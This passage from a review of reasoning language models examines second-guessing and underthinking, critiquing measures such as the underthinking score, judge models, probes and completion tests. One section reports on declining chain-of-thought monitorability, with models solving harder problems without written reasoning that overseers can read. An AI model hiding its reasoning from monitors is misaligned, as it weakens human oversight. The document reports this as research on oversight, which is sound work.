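The models passed nearly every time in most conditions. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and larger models generally recovered better. The strongest models passed more than 99% of the time after five successive wrong steps with some of their own reasoning between steps.

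A classifier then marked whether each of the next 20 sentences expressed doubt. In unedited traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after noise or errors and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in traces that ended with the right answer.

When the researchers inserted a correct step into a trace by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the model still wrote "Wait" before agreeing with the step. Since the step contained no error, its unfamiliar style may have triggered the doubt.

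Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same assertive style, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of sentences. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models recover from errors. That is plausible, but the paraphrases rewrote everything before the cut, so losing some other feature of the model's usual style could also have lowered accuracy.

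The edits also changed the length of the traces. After a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote 9% to 32% more than in the original trace. The ninth, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote almost five times as much, but it did the same after a correct step. After a Wikipedia paragraph, every model wrote at least 53% more. Paraphrasing shortened the traces of seven models by 22% to 62%, while the other two wrote more than three times as much.

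Models can doubt a faulty step without being trained on long reasoning traces. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into the reasoning of a range of open-weight models, and even models without that training often corrected them. Training for long reasoning may therefore strengthen a tendency the models already have.

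### Inserting doubt into a sound trace

The most direct test would be to take traces that have just reached a right answer, add an expression of doubt to half of them, and compare how many answers change in each half. The unaltered half matters because some answers change without added doubt, as they did when Zhou, Rong and Lin let a small model continue from right answers.

Von Recum and colleagues came close to this test on their logic problems, where they added "Wait" immediately after each edit. When the edit was a correct step, the added word had almost no effect, changing the share of problems passed by between −0.04 and +0.57 percentage points. This held even 90% of the way through the trace, where the model has often already reached an answer. When the edit was the opening of an unrelated trace, the share rose by 7 to 21 points. The pass criterion could miss some harm to sound traces,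 since a problem still counts as passed if the number of correct continuations falls from eight to five.

To force revisions, Zeng and colleagues inserted a word of doubt after a finished answer, which lowered accuracy for two of the five models. But each insertion also forced the model to keep writing, so the results can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the extra reasoning.

*DoubtBench* (Ahuja, Dwivedi and Kurmi, 2026) tested the effects of self-doubt and checking separately by varying the prompt. Six small conventional models answered 6,400 generated tasks with instructions that expressed self-doubt, asked for a check, did both, or did neither. Adding self-doubt to a request for checking improved accuracy in three models and reduced it in the other three, with changes ranging from −1.4 to +2.6 points.

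Some of the effect may come from longer responses, because unfinished ones counted as wrong. When asked to show its working, Llama 3.1 8B reached the length limit before finishing on 7.5% of tasks with the checking instruction alone and 13.6% with self-doubt added. The experiment provides little evidence about reasoning models, which express doubt without a prompt, but it shows that a request to check and an expression of doubt can have different effects.

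An isolated expression of doubt thus seems too weak to explain most lost answers. The problem itself probably matters more. In Zhou, Rong and Lin's repeated runs, much of the loss came from a handful of problems, which would be surprising if a stray "Wait" could easily undo any right answer.

### What a model's activations reveal

A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, often contain information about whether its answer is right. So a lack of internal information often can't explain why a model doubts right and wrong answers alike. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted this information with probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations.

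Researchers split reasoning traces at words like "wait" and "alternatively", then had another language model mark each intermediate answer as right or wrong. They trained a probe to predict that mark from the reasoning model's activations at the end of each segment. The probes classified 62% to 91% of answers correctly, depending on the model and the type of problem.

Those percentages should be compared with a baseline, because some models' intermediate answers were mostly right. The probe for QwQ scored 83% on grade-school mathematics, about what it would have scored by calling every answer right. The probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 91% on AIME, which is much more impressive because only about half of that model's answers were right, but that test had only 104 answers to 25 problems.

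A better measure is the AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Most of the probes scored above 0.7, and the probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME scored above 0.9. The probes did not always transfer to new subjects. One trained on grade-school mathematics for R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored only 0.56 on logic problems.

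Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the model fully used this information. They stopped R1-Distill-Llama-8B once the probe gave an intermediate answer a high enough probability of being correct. On MATH problems, this saved 19% of tokens with accuracy unchanged at 88.6%, or 24% with accuracy down to 88.2%, which shows that the model had kept writing after its activations indicated a right answer.

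The probe may read a signal that the model itself doesn't use. The researchers trained the probe with the answer key, so it can use any pattern in the activations that correlates with being right. The activations might reflect that the problem is easy, for example, or that the same answer has come up several times. The model may not have learned to stop when such a pattern appears. To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes, as steering experiments try to do.

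However, models reconsider less when their activations indicate confidence, although they don't stop altogether. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses a probe on these activations to estimate a model's confidence in its final answer. When confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout the trace, the model reconsidered earlier reasoning in 1.4% of steps, compared with 3.2% in other traces.

Using the probe to decide when to stop saved tokens but did not raise accuracy. If the probe had reliably identified right answers that the model was about to overturn, stopping there should have raised accuracy. The model may have overturned right answers too rarely to affect the result, or its activations may have indicated uncertainty in exactly those cases.

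### Right solutions found early in easy puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) examines what a model writes after solving an easy puzzle. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. In one, Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. A simulator checked each solution the model wrote in its trace.

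On easy versions of a puzzle, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. For Tower of Hanoi with one to four disks, accuracy tended to fall as the trace went on. With five to seven disks it rose slightly, and with eight or more it stayed near zero.

The researchers describe the extra exploration on easy puzzles as wasted computation. They don't show that the model abandoned its right solutions, so this is evidence of overthinking rather than second-guessing. Their method may also exaggerate the decline because they recorded each distinct solution only once. Confirming a right solution several times would add nothing, while every new wrong attempt would count.

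*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the main published objection, argues that the apparent collapse in reasoning on harder puzzles partly reflected limits on output length and puzzles with no solution. Neither problem explains the pattern on the smallest Tower of Hanoi puzzles, which are all solvable and need at most 15 moves.

### When only the stated answer changes

Sometimes a model gives up a right answer without any reversal in the trace, as in the tonsil example. Li and colleagues found this less often on grade-school mathematics, where it made up 32% of Qwen3-32B's first right-to-wrong changes, compared with about half elsewhere. That may be because the working ends with the number that the reply has to repeat.

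A separate trace seems to make the mismatch more likely. With Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode off, the share on multiple-choice questions fell to 13–15%. The share was 53% on one of the same question sets for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with a separate trace. It was about 20% for Gemma-4-31B, which wrote its working inside the reply.

Li and colleagues also checked which answer letter Qwen3-32B found most probable after finishing its trace. In 84% of the mismatched cases, that letter was still correct, so the problem arose when the model turned its conclusion into a reply. Regenerating the reply to match the trace did more harm than good overall. After repeated challenges, traces often contained the user's wrong suggestion as well as the right answer.

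All of these cases followed an objection from a user, so they don't show how often the mismatch occurs unprompted.

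## How is underthinking defined and measured?

Wang and colleagues introduced the standard measure of underthinking in a January 2025 paper, later presented at NeurIPS. They split each trace into thoughts, used other language models to identify which thoughts could have led to the right answer, and calculated how much of each wrong response came after the first such thought. The result therefore depends on where they split the trace and how unfinished thoughts are classified.

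### Splitting a trace into thoughts

Wang and colleagues mainly tested QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. They also tested a preview version of R1, but only on mathematics, because its website allowed 50 messages a day. The problems came from three sets: the 134 hardest (level 5) problems in MATH-500, the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

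To find the switches, the researchers read QwQ's responses and collected the expressions it used when it changed approach, such as "alternatively". They then used Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional language model, to find every such expression in a response and classify it as introducing a new approach or as merely stylistic. They divided the response into thoughts at the expressions that introduced a new approach.

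The second step matters because reasoning models often use words like "alternatively" without starting a new approach, as in "Alternatively, I can write this as 3/4." The method can still miss a switch that isn't marked by a listed expression. The list also came from QwQ's writing, so it may fit R1 less well.

Every model had more thoughts per response as problems got harder across the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Kang and colleagues found that models reflect more on easy problems, but they counted the stretches between stated answers, and a model struggling with a hard problem can change approach many times before it states any answer.

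### Judging an unfinished thought

Two smaller models distilled from R1, with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, acted as judges. Each judge received the problem, one thought and the correct answer. The prompt instructed it to check the thought, continue the same line of reasoning to the end if it could lead to the correct answer, and give up if it couldn't or if the judge was unsure. The judge then rated its confidence out of 2. A thought counted as correct if at least one judge gave it a 2.

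Wang and colleagues tested the judges on QwQ's responses to 90 AIME problems. They used the last thought in each response, since the final answer shows whether that thought succeeded. Of these thoughts, 35 were correct and 55 were incorrect. The researchers shortened the correct ones so that both groups averaged about 278 tokens. The judges correctly classified 82.9% of the correct thoughts and 81.8% of the incorrect ones.

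An error rate of 18% per thought can produce a higher error rate per response, because a wrong response can contain many thoughts and the judges need to accept only one of them. If a response contained six hopeless thoughts and the judges wrongly accepted each with a probability of 18%, independently, the chance of at least one mistaken acceptance would be about 70%. The real figure is probably lower, since a judge that misreads a problem once is likely to misread it again, so the errors probably aren't independent. But early thoughts may be harder to judge than last thoughts, which often end in an answer that the judge can compare with the correct one. An early thought may stop before it reaches an answer.

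The judges' verdict is also a prediction, and it doesn't show whether the original model would have reached the answer by continuing. Finding that out requires a completion test, in which the model has to finish the thought it abandoned.

### The score

Suppose a model gives $N$ wrong responses on a test. Let $T_i$ be the number of tokens in the $i$-th wrong response, and let $G_i$ be the number from its beginning to the end of the first thought that the judges accept. The underthinking score is

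$$U = \frac{1}{N}\left[\left(1 - \frac{G_1}{T_1}\right) + \dots + \left(1 - \frac{G_N}{T_N}\right)\right].$$

Each term is the share of a wrong response that the model wrote after its first good thought. If the judges accept none of the thoughts, $G_i$ is defined as $T_i$ and the term is zero, because the model had no promising line to abandon.

Their example is a problem with two equations that resemble those of ellipses, one centred at (0, 0) and the other at (20, 11). In its first thought, QwQ recognises this and sets the two expressions equal, which is a valid way to find the points that satisfy both. That thought ends after 411 tokens. QwQ then goes through 24 more thoughts and finishes with a guess, after 7,681 tokens in all. The term for this response is

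$$1 - \frac{411}{7{,}681} = 0.946,$$

so almost 95% of the response came after the good idea. The paper's tables multiply the scores by 100.

### What Wang and colleagues found

On AIME 2024, wrong responses were 3.25 times as long as right ones (225% more tokens) and had about 5.2 times as many thought switches (418% more). They therefore had roughly 37% less text per switch, which means the model moved on sooner. Two conventional models, Qwen-Math-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, showed no significant difference in length between right and wrong responses.

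The paper attributes the extra tokens to switching, but this comparison can't show that switching caused the errors, because hard problems lead to more switching and more errors.

In more than 70% of wrong responses, the judges accepted at least one thought, and in more than half they accepted over 10% of the thoughts. Since the judges also accepted 18% of the incorrect thoughts in the check, neither figure is strong evidence by itself. The judges also accepted a notable share of the first few thoughts in wrong responses. Underthinking would produce this pattern, but so could openings that only set the problem up correctly.

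The table below gives the scores. Each accuracy corresponds to a whole number of problems, which suggests that each model answered each problem once. On that assumption, the number of wrong responses can be calculated from the accuracy.

| Test set | Model | Accuracy | Wrong responses | Underthinking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, level 5 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 84.3% | 21 | 58.2 |
| MATH-500, level 5 | DeepSeek-R1-Preview | 83.6% | 22 | 61.5 |
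| MATH-500, level 5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.5% | 10 | 65.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | QwQ-32B-Preview | 59.6% | 80 | 48.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2% | 53 | 58.8 |
| AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 46.7% | 16 | 65.0 |
| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Preview | 46.7% | 16 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3% | 8 | 37.0 |

R1 is more accurate than QwQ on all three sets, but its underthinking score is worse (higher) on two of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may explore longer when it is uncertain, without getting closer to the answer. On AIME, where R1's underthinking score is much better than QwQ's, they suggest that R1's training may suit the problems.

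The differences may be due to chance, because some of these averages cover very few responses. R1's score on AIME comes from only eight wrong responses, so a single one could move it by as much as 12.5 points. Later in the paper, Wang and colleagues test a penalty on switching, using 32 responses per problem. There they report a "weighted" score, which counts every right response as zero. Dividing this score by the share of responses that were wrong gives the average per wrong response. For R1 on AIME, that is 14.6 ÷ 0.262, or about 56, far above the original 37. For QwQ it is about 66, almost the same as before. R1 still does better, but its lead shrinks from 28 points to 10.

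The same calculation casts doubt on the results for the two sets where the more accurate model scored worse. QwQ's average over repeated responses is about 69 on the MATH-500 problems and 59 on GPQA, both slightly above R1's original scores. The paper has no repeated responses from R1 on those sets, and R1's scores might have risen too, so it is unclear which model underthinks more there.

The weighted score also does not measure underthinking alone, because it falls whenever accuracy rises. With the switching penalty, QwQ's weighted score on AIME fell from 40.6 to 35.8, but its average score per wrong response fell only from about 66 to 64.

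### What the score leaves out

Even with perfect judges and plenty of responses, a more accurate model could get a worse score, because the average covers only wrong responses and so compares models with different accuracies on different problems. Suppose a model gets 40 problems wrong. On 20 of them it has no good idea and scores 0, and on the other 20 it abandons a good idea and scores 0.9, so its average is 0.45. If a better version solves ten of the problems on which the first had no good idea, and nothing else changes, the average rises to 0.6.

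Correct responses can contain underthinking too. The measure most often used for them is outcome efficiency, introduced in the overthinking paper by Chen and colleagues. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the share of a response's tokens that the model uses to reach its first correct answer. For QwQ's response to 2 plus 3, it is 39 ÷ 901, or about 4%. But suppose a model drops a sound method after 400 tokens, tries several others, and reaches the right answer at token 7,000 of 7,100. Its outcome efficiency is almost 99%, and the underthinking score doesn't apply because the answer is right. Neither measure captures the thousands of tokens spent after the model dropped a method that worked. Peng and colleagues come closer to measuring this by counting the switches in correct responses, although a count doesn't distinguish sensible switches from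 premature ones.

The score also depends on where the segmenting model places the boundaries. If it had missed the first switch in the ellipse example and merged the 411-token thought with a second one of 600 tokens, and the judges had still accepted the merged thought, the score would have been 0.868 instead of 0.946. An extra boundary can distort the score more. Suppose a response spends 1,000 tokens on one approach and makes an arithmetic slip near the end. As a single thought, it scores zero whether or not the judges accept it. If the segmenting model wrongly inserts a boundary after 300 tokens and the judges accept the first part, it scores 0.7, even though the response never changes approach.

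The underthinking score counts everything after the first good thought as waste. The model might return to its good idea later and make a calculation error, or try a second method that was just as promising. It might also finish the good thought and then overturn the answer, as DeepSeek-R1 did in the round-table problem. If that trace ended in a wrong answer, it would get a high underthinking score even though the model had worked its first idea through to the end. The score therefore mixes underthinking with second-guessing, and Wang and colleagues' results don't show how much of each it contains.

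The score also depends on how much the model writes after abandoning a good idea, so it can be low even when a model gives up. Other researchers had found reasoning models writing "I give up" partway through puzzles from an American radio quiz, and Wang and colleagues regard this as a form of underthinking. But if QwQ had given up on the ellipse problem right after its first thought, almost no text would have followed the good idea, and the score would have been close to zero.

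### Measures that don't judge thoughts

*PREMISE* (2025) proposes a measure that uses neither the boundaries nor the judges. It is meant to capture how early a wrong trace reaches the point after which a correct solution is no longer possible. For a trace of $L$ tokens, $k^*$ is the smallest number of opening tokens that some correct trace also begins with, and the underthinking score is $1 - k^*/L$.

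As written, the formula doesn't do that. If a correct trace shares the first 500 tokens of a wrong one, it also shares the first token, so $k^*$ is 1 whenever it exists and the score is always close to 1. Using the largest such number would fit the stated aim better, but the score would then nearly always be close to zero, because almost any wrong trace could in principle continue with "Wait, that's wrong" and a correct solution.

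A usable measure of underthinking has to estimate how likely the model is to succeed from each point in its reasoning. *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely* (2025) estimates something similar by stopping a trace after each segment, having the model answer several times, and recording how often it is right. In wrong responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a fair number of segments had a high success rate. This approach needs no judge, but it gives higher scores to thoughts that are nearly finished. A sound method abandoned after two steps would get a low success rate, because the model has to answer before it can do the remaining work.

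### Other ways to find a switch

Counting marker words is the easiest method. In Wang and colleagues' repeated AIME runs, QwQ-32B-Preview used 16.1 switching words per response, R1 used 13.8, and the 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation used 8.2. The distillation was less accurate than R1, so fewer switching words don't necessarily mean better reasoning.

Segmenting a reasoning trace by marker words can agree fairly well with a language model's segmentation. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, split traces at words like "therefore", "however" and "finally", and merged fragments shorter than 100 characters. On GPQA traces from a 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation, their boundaries agreed with GPT-5 Mini's 91.5% of the time. But these boundaries were meant to separate individual steps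 of reasoning. A "therefore" usually continues an approach, so the agreement doesn't show that marker words find changes of approach equally well.

Many studies use simpler boundaries. According to *Reasoning Jury*, most of the literature starts a new step at every blank line, which works less well for models that use line breaks differently. *The Shape of Overthinking* treats every line of its 6,000 traces as a segment and has the model that wrote the traces label each one. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends blank lines as a practical default, partly because they often match the steps in a large set of human annotations, but acknowledges that researchers have done little to validate any segmentation method.

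Language models are not obviously more reliable for segmenting traces. *Reasoning Jury* warns that they can place the boundaries differently each time they process the same trace, and may even change the text while copying it. Wang and colleagues report their judges' accuracy, but not the accuracy of the segmentation that the judges depend on.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SmartSwitch*, measure underthinking by counting short thoughts. They use DeepSeek-V3 to split a trace into thoughts, then count those with fewer than $L$ tokens and call the total the underthinking frequency. On AIME 2024, all six models they tested had many short thoughts. With $L$ set to 100 tokens, short thoughts were more common on harder problems and in wrong answers.

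This count is easy to calculate, but a short thought isn't necessarily a premature one. The count includes a hopeless idea rejected after 60 tokens but misses a nearly finished solution abandoned after 600. It also depends on the threshold. A limit of 100 tokens would presumably miss most of the thoughts in the paper's own example of underthinking, an R1 trace with 74 thoughts of around 150 tokens each. Because the measure is a total and not a share, longer traces tend to score higher.

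Quick switching may be a sign of weakness in some models but a workable way of searching in others. QwQ-32B, the successor to the preview model that Wang and colleagues tested, had the most short thoughts of the six models. It was also the most accurate of the five whose accuracies the paper reports, scoring 79.5% on AIME 2024. Among the four R1 distillations, however, the smallest model had the most short thoughts and the lowest accuracy.

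Peng and colleagues look for switches that no marker word announces, using the model's uncertainty about its next token. At each position, the model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a probability $P(v)$, and the entropy

$$H(P) = -\sum_v P(v)\log P(v)$$

measures how widely it spreads those probabilities. If the model is certain of the next token, the entropy is zero. If four tokens are equally likely, it is about 1.39 (using natural logarithms). Peng and colleagues divide the trace at blank lines and count a boundary as a switch if the next step opens with a marker phrase, or if the entropy is high on both sides of the boundary.

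In one example, a model working on a problem about regular polygons gets stuck after a long discussion of angles and arcs. It then writes "Let me think about the coordinates..." and switches to a different method. None of the listed phrases appears, but the entropy rises sharply around the boundary.

High entropy has other causes, so the threshold needs tuning. For each model, Peng and colleagues chose the lowest threshold at which at least 80% of the detected boundaries were real switches. Up to a fifth of the detected boundaries could be false alarms, and the criterion doesn't measure how many real switches the method misses. *TRACES* (2026), which compares several segmentation methods, notes that entropy-based boundaries often fall between equations that belong to the same step. Computing entropy also requires the model's token probabilities, which are easy to obtain from an open-weight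 model but often unavailable for a closed one.

### Why the trace has to be readable

All of these methods require a readable trace, which researchers usually don't have for the most capable models. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *Capable yet Parsimonious* that companies with closed models typically hide the raw trace and show only the final answer or a summary. A summary is a poor substitute because it is likely to omit abandoned approaches, and calculating the score requires the length of the original text.

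Access to the full trace may not be enough either, since models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that in tests of models before their release, several of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected. The report is about overseeing AI agents, but researchers who study underthinking also rely on models' written reasoning.

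One test measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model could solve without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to an account of the results on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks and gives a similar best guess of 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate is rough because the model solved nearly everything in the test.

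The trend is likely to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., OpenAI, 2026) found that models become better at reasoning without a written trace when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Developers are unlikely to give up better prediction to keep traces complete.

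These tests show what models can do without writing their reasoning down, but not whether they leave switches out of their ordinary traces. Still, there are signs that newer traces contain less of the reasoning process. Luo and colleagues find that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning looks short and direct, with little branching and many elementary steps left out. A trace like that would show little underthinking by any of the measures above, whether the model chose a good approach at the start and stayed with it or considered and dropped several others before writing anything down.

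## Would the abandoned lines have worked?

Some abandoned lines would have led to the right answer, but nobody has shown that dropping them causes a large share of wrong answers. The best-known evidence relies on judges whose error rate could account for most of the result. Making a model finish its abandoned lines is a more direct test, but the results need to be compared with having the model start again from the question. On puzzles where a program can check whether a line could still lead to a solution, abandoning a good one mostly wasted tokens.

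### Harder problems bring more switching and more errors

Wang and colleagues considered two explanations for the extra switching in wrong responses. The model may find a promising approach and fail to stick with it, or it may not understand the problem and so try one hopeless approach after another. In the second case, switching does no harm, and it correlates with wrong answers only because both are more common on hard problems.

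Suppose a model writes 100 traces on easy problems, each with two switches, and gets 90 right. It writes another 100 on hard problems, each with ten switches, and gets 20 right. The right traces then average 3.5 switches and the wrong ones 9.1, even though right and wrong traces on equally hard problems have the same number. Zhang and colleagues' count of short thoughts has the same weakness, since it rises with difficulty as well as with errors.

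Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how well a problem's difficulty alone can predict whether a solution is correct. Bulut scored each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions to 91,573 problems only by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded. This score ignores the solution's own trace, yet its AUC was 0.873. Bulut also trained a probe on the first four tokens of traces from a 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation. Its AUC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496, no better than guessing, at separating right from wrong traces on the same problem. These tests did not cover switch counts, but the predictive power of a switch count could also come from difficulty.

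Sampling many traces on one problem and comparing the number of switches in the right and wrong ones would control for the problem's difficulty. Even if the wrong traces had more switches, switching might not be the cause of the errors, because a bad start could lead to both the switching and the errors.

Several studies come close to this comparison. In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 responses per problem from two small models and found that longer responses were less often right, even on the same problem. But they didn't count how often the models switched approaches. When they read examples, they blamed early mistakes, such as choosing a wrong approach or overanalysing the problem's assumptions, which differs from dropping a good approach.

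*Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) uses 16 traces per question from a 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation and keeps only the questions with both right and wrong traces. It splits the traces at transition words and relates final accuracy to whether the right answer had already appeared before the transition word. This is closer to a study of second-guessing than of premature abandonment, and it concludes that transition words can raise accuracy when the model uses them judiciously. Wang and colleagues collected 32 responses per problem to test a switching penalty, which would be enough to compare switch counts between right and wrong responses to the same problem, but they report the counts only for both groups combined.

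### What the judges' errors could produce

Wang and colleagues used the judges' verdicts to separate the two explanations, and found that over 70% of wrong responses contain a correct thought. But the judges labeled 18% of incorrect thoughts as correct, and that error alone could produce a figure close to 70%.

If a response contains $m$ worthless thoughts and the judges wrongly accept each with probability $f$, independently, then

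$$P(\text{at least one false pass}) = 1-(1-f)^m.$$

With $f = 0.18$ and seven thoughts, this is about 75%. But the accuracy check covered only 55 incorrect thoughts, so $f$ could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. That range puts the result for seven thoughts between 52% and 92%.

The judges often accepted over 10% of a response's thoughts, but this adds little evidence, because wrongly accepting one thought out of seven already gives 14%.

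The calculation probably overstates the problem, because the errors are unlikely to be fully independent. The judges also accepted early thoughts more often than later ones. If every acceptance were a random error made at a constant rate, the acceptance rate would be roughly the same at each position.

This decline is the paper's best evidence for underthinking, but opening thoughts that only set up the problem could contribute to it. The mix of responses also changes with position, because only responses with at least 20 thoughts have a twentieth, and those probably come from the problems the model understood least. Following the same responses across positions would remove this second cause.

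### Making the model finish an abandoned thought

Peng and colleagues replaced the judges' prediction with a completion test. They split 1,051 responses per model to Olympiad-level problems into thoughts. For each thought, they gave the model only the question and that thought, and had it continue to an answer. They counted the thought as promising if the answer was right.

The experiment kept the model from switching again by making certain words almost impossible to produce. These included "alternatively" and "wait", but also "but", "check", "verify" and "now", so the restriction also suppressed much ordinary checking. A good thought could therefore fail because the model couldn't catch a mistake.

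Peng and colleagues plot the position of the first correct thought for the 1.5B R1 distillation on MATH-500 and for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024. They conclude that models often find a good thought early and then keep switching. But these models get 82% and 62% of the problems right, so an early good thought is unsurprising in many of the traces. The share of all thoughts that proved promising is more informative:

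| Model | Thoughts | Kept as promising | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 16,177 | 2,054 | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15,185 | 1,757 | 11.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 13,389 | 1,842 | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15,500 | 1,877 | 12.1% |

The true pass rates are higher, because Peng and colleagues also removed examples that were too long for training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another language model, rated about 8% of a sample of the discarded thoughts as potentially viable. Counting those would raise the share of promising thoughts from 12% to roughly 20%, although the paper gives no error rate for these ratings. Either way, most thoughts did not lead to a right answer when the model had to finish them. But each response contained about 14 thoughts, so even 12% amounts to nearly two promising ones per response.

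Some of these thoughts may already have been complete. In one example, Qwen3-8B has to find three coefficients, and the right answer is (6, 31, −1). It writes 11 thoughts before running out of tokens. By the third thought it is checking values it has found, starting with 6, and in the tenth it tests all three correct values together. The model had the right answer but didn't settle on it, which is closer to second-guessing than to underthinking. The completion test can't distinguish the two, because a thought that already contains the right answer should also pass easily.

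### The missing control

If a model solves a problem 60% of the time from scratch, it will probably solve it about 60% of the time when someone adds a useless thought to the question. Six out of ten useless thoughts would then look promising. Only the difference $v_i - v_0$ is evidence about the thought, where $v_i$ is the success rate with the thought and $v_0$ is the rate from the question alone. Researchers should measure both rates with the same words suppressed and the same token limit.

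Peng and colleagues don't report $v_0$ for their Olympiad-level problems, but it can be high on other benchmarks. When they suppressed reflection words and gave Qwen3-8B only the question, as a baseline, it solved 92.8% of MATH-500 and 55.8% of AIME 2024. The problems in the completion test are probably harder for the model, but an average $v_0$ of only 12% could produce a pass rate like the one in the table even if none of the thoughts were useful.

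The length of the continuations also suggests that the abandoned thoughts supplied only part of the solutions. Qwen3-8B's continuations averaged 6,912 tokens, including those that failed, while its complete responses averaged 4,724 tokens on MATH-500 and 10,895 on AIME 2024. A continuation that long leaves the model plenty of room to solve the problem from scratch.

Models can also succeed after starting from a wrong thought. In a separate test, Peng and colleagues took first thoughts that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had judged incorrect and let the original models continue from them. The 1.5B model still reached the right answer 13.2% of the time, and Qwen3-8B 23.5% of the time. The models were free to switch, so they could abandon the bad thought. Suppressing a list of words makes switching harder, but a model can change method without using any of them.

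On problems a model can solve, the text it continues from may have surprisingly little effect on whether it reaches the right answer. Von Recum and colleagues found that models usually recovered even from an irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph. Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted a false correction, which announced an error and gave a specific wrong answer, at 90 points where a small model already had the right answer. The continuations still reached the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. This was easier than recovering from a worthless thought because the correct working was still in the trace, but it shows why a successful continuation is weak evidence by itself that the abandoned line was sound.

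One continuation per thought is also too few to judge whether the thought was promising. Bulut ran four more continuations from each of 148 points where one to three of the first four had succeeded. At 55 of those points, three to five of the eight continuations succeeded. A single continuation from such a point has a roughly even chance of success, so it is better to treat "promising" as a probability than as a yes-or-no label.

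### Continuing from inside a trace

Other researchers keep everything the model had written up to a given point and generate a new completion from there. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025), for example, describes doing this at the end of every thought. This method reproduces the model's original choice more closely than testing one thought in isolation does. But mistakes in the earlier text can affect the new completion, and a model that is free to switch may not finish the thought being tested.

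In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) cut failed Qwen3-4B traces on AIME 2026 at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each. They also measured success from the question alone, which is the missing control. In the traces they show, success is high at the early points, then drops sharply and stays low. The model could have lost a good idea at the drop or made a mistake there. High success at the first points may reflect only the model's chance of solving the problem from scratch, because it has written so little. The token limit could also cause part of the decline, because it includes the retained text and so leaves less room for later continuations.

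*Re²* offers less support for the underthinking explanation. Wang, Xu and colleagues cut wrong responses at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length and compared continuations from those points with fresh attempts. For most wrong responses, continuations from the 20% point were already much less accurate than fresh attempts, so the model seems more likely to have started badly than to have abandoned a good start.

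But it doesn't rule out very early abandonment. In the ellipse example from Wang and colleagues, the promising first thought ended after 5% of the response. By the 20% point, the model had written about a thousand more tokens, so a continuation from there would test the effect of abandoning the thought rather than whether the thought would have worked. Later cuts are even less informative. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) gives an example in which the model rewrites the last quarter of a wrong trace and continues with much the same faulty reasoning.

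*Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely* reports high success rates inside wrong responses, but each rate is the highest of many noisy estimates for one response, so it tends to be too high. Similarly, when a response contains many worthless thoughts, a judge tends to pass at least one by mistake.

### Does earlier work make a solution possible or only cheaper?

A continuation can also beat a fresh attempt simply because less work remains. Bulut tested this on 89 MATH problems with two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. When each continuation was first limited to 1,024 reasoning tokens, Ministral-3's success rate sometimes jumped partway through a trace. The jump came when the remaining work fitted the limit, not when the model made a breakthrough. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it could solve the same problems from only the first 16 tokens of the trace.

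Bulut therefore gave both sides the same total budget. If $p(t;B)$ is the success rate after keeping $t$ tokens and allowing $B$ more, and $R(t+B)$ is the success rate of a fresh attempt with $t+B$ tokens, the advantage of the earlier work is

$$\text{adv}(t) = p(t;B) - R(t+B).$$

Only one of the 178 problem-model pairs met Bulut's criteria for work that a restart could not replace. The criteria required an advantage of at least 50 percentage points on a problem that fresh attempts of 4,096 tokens did not reliably solve.

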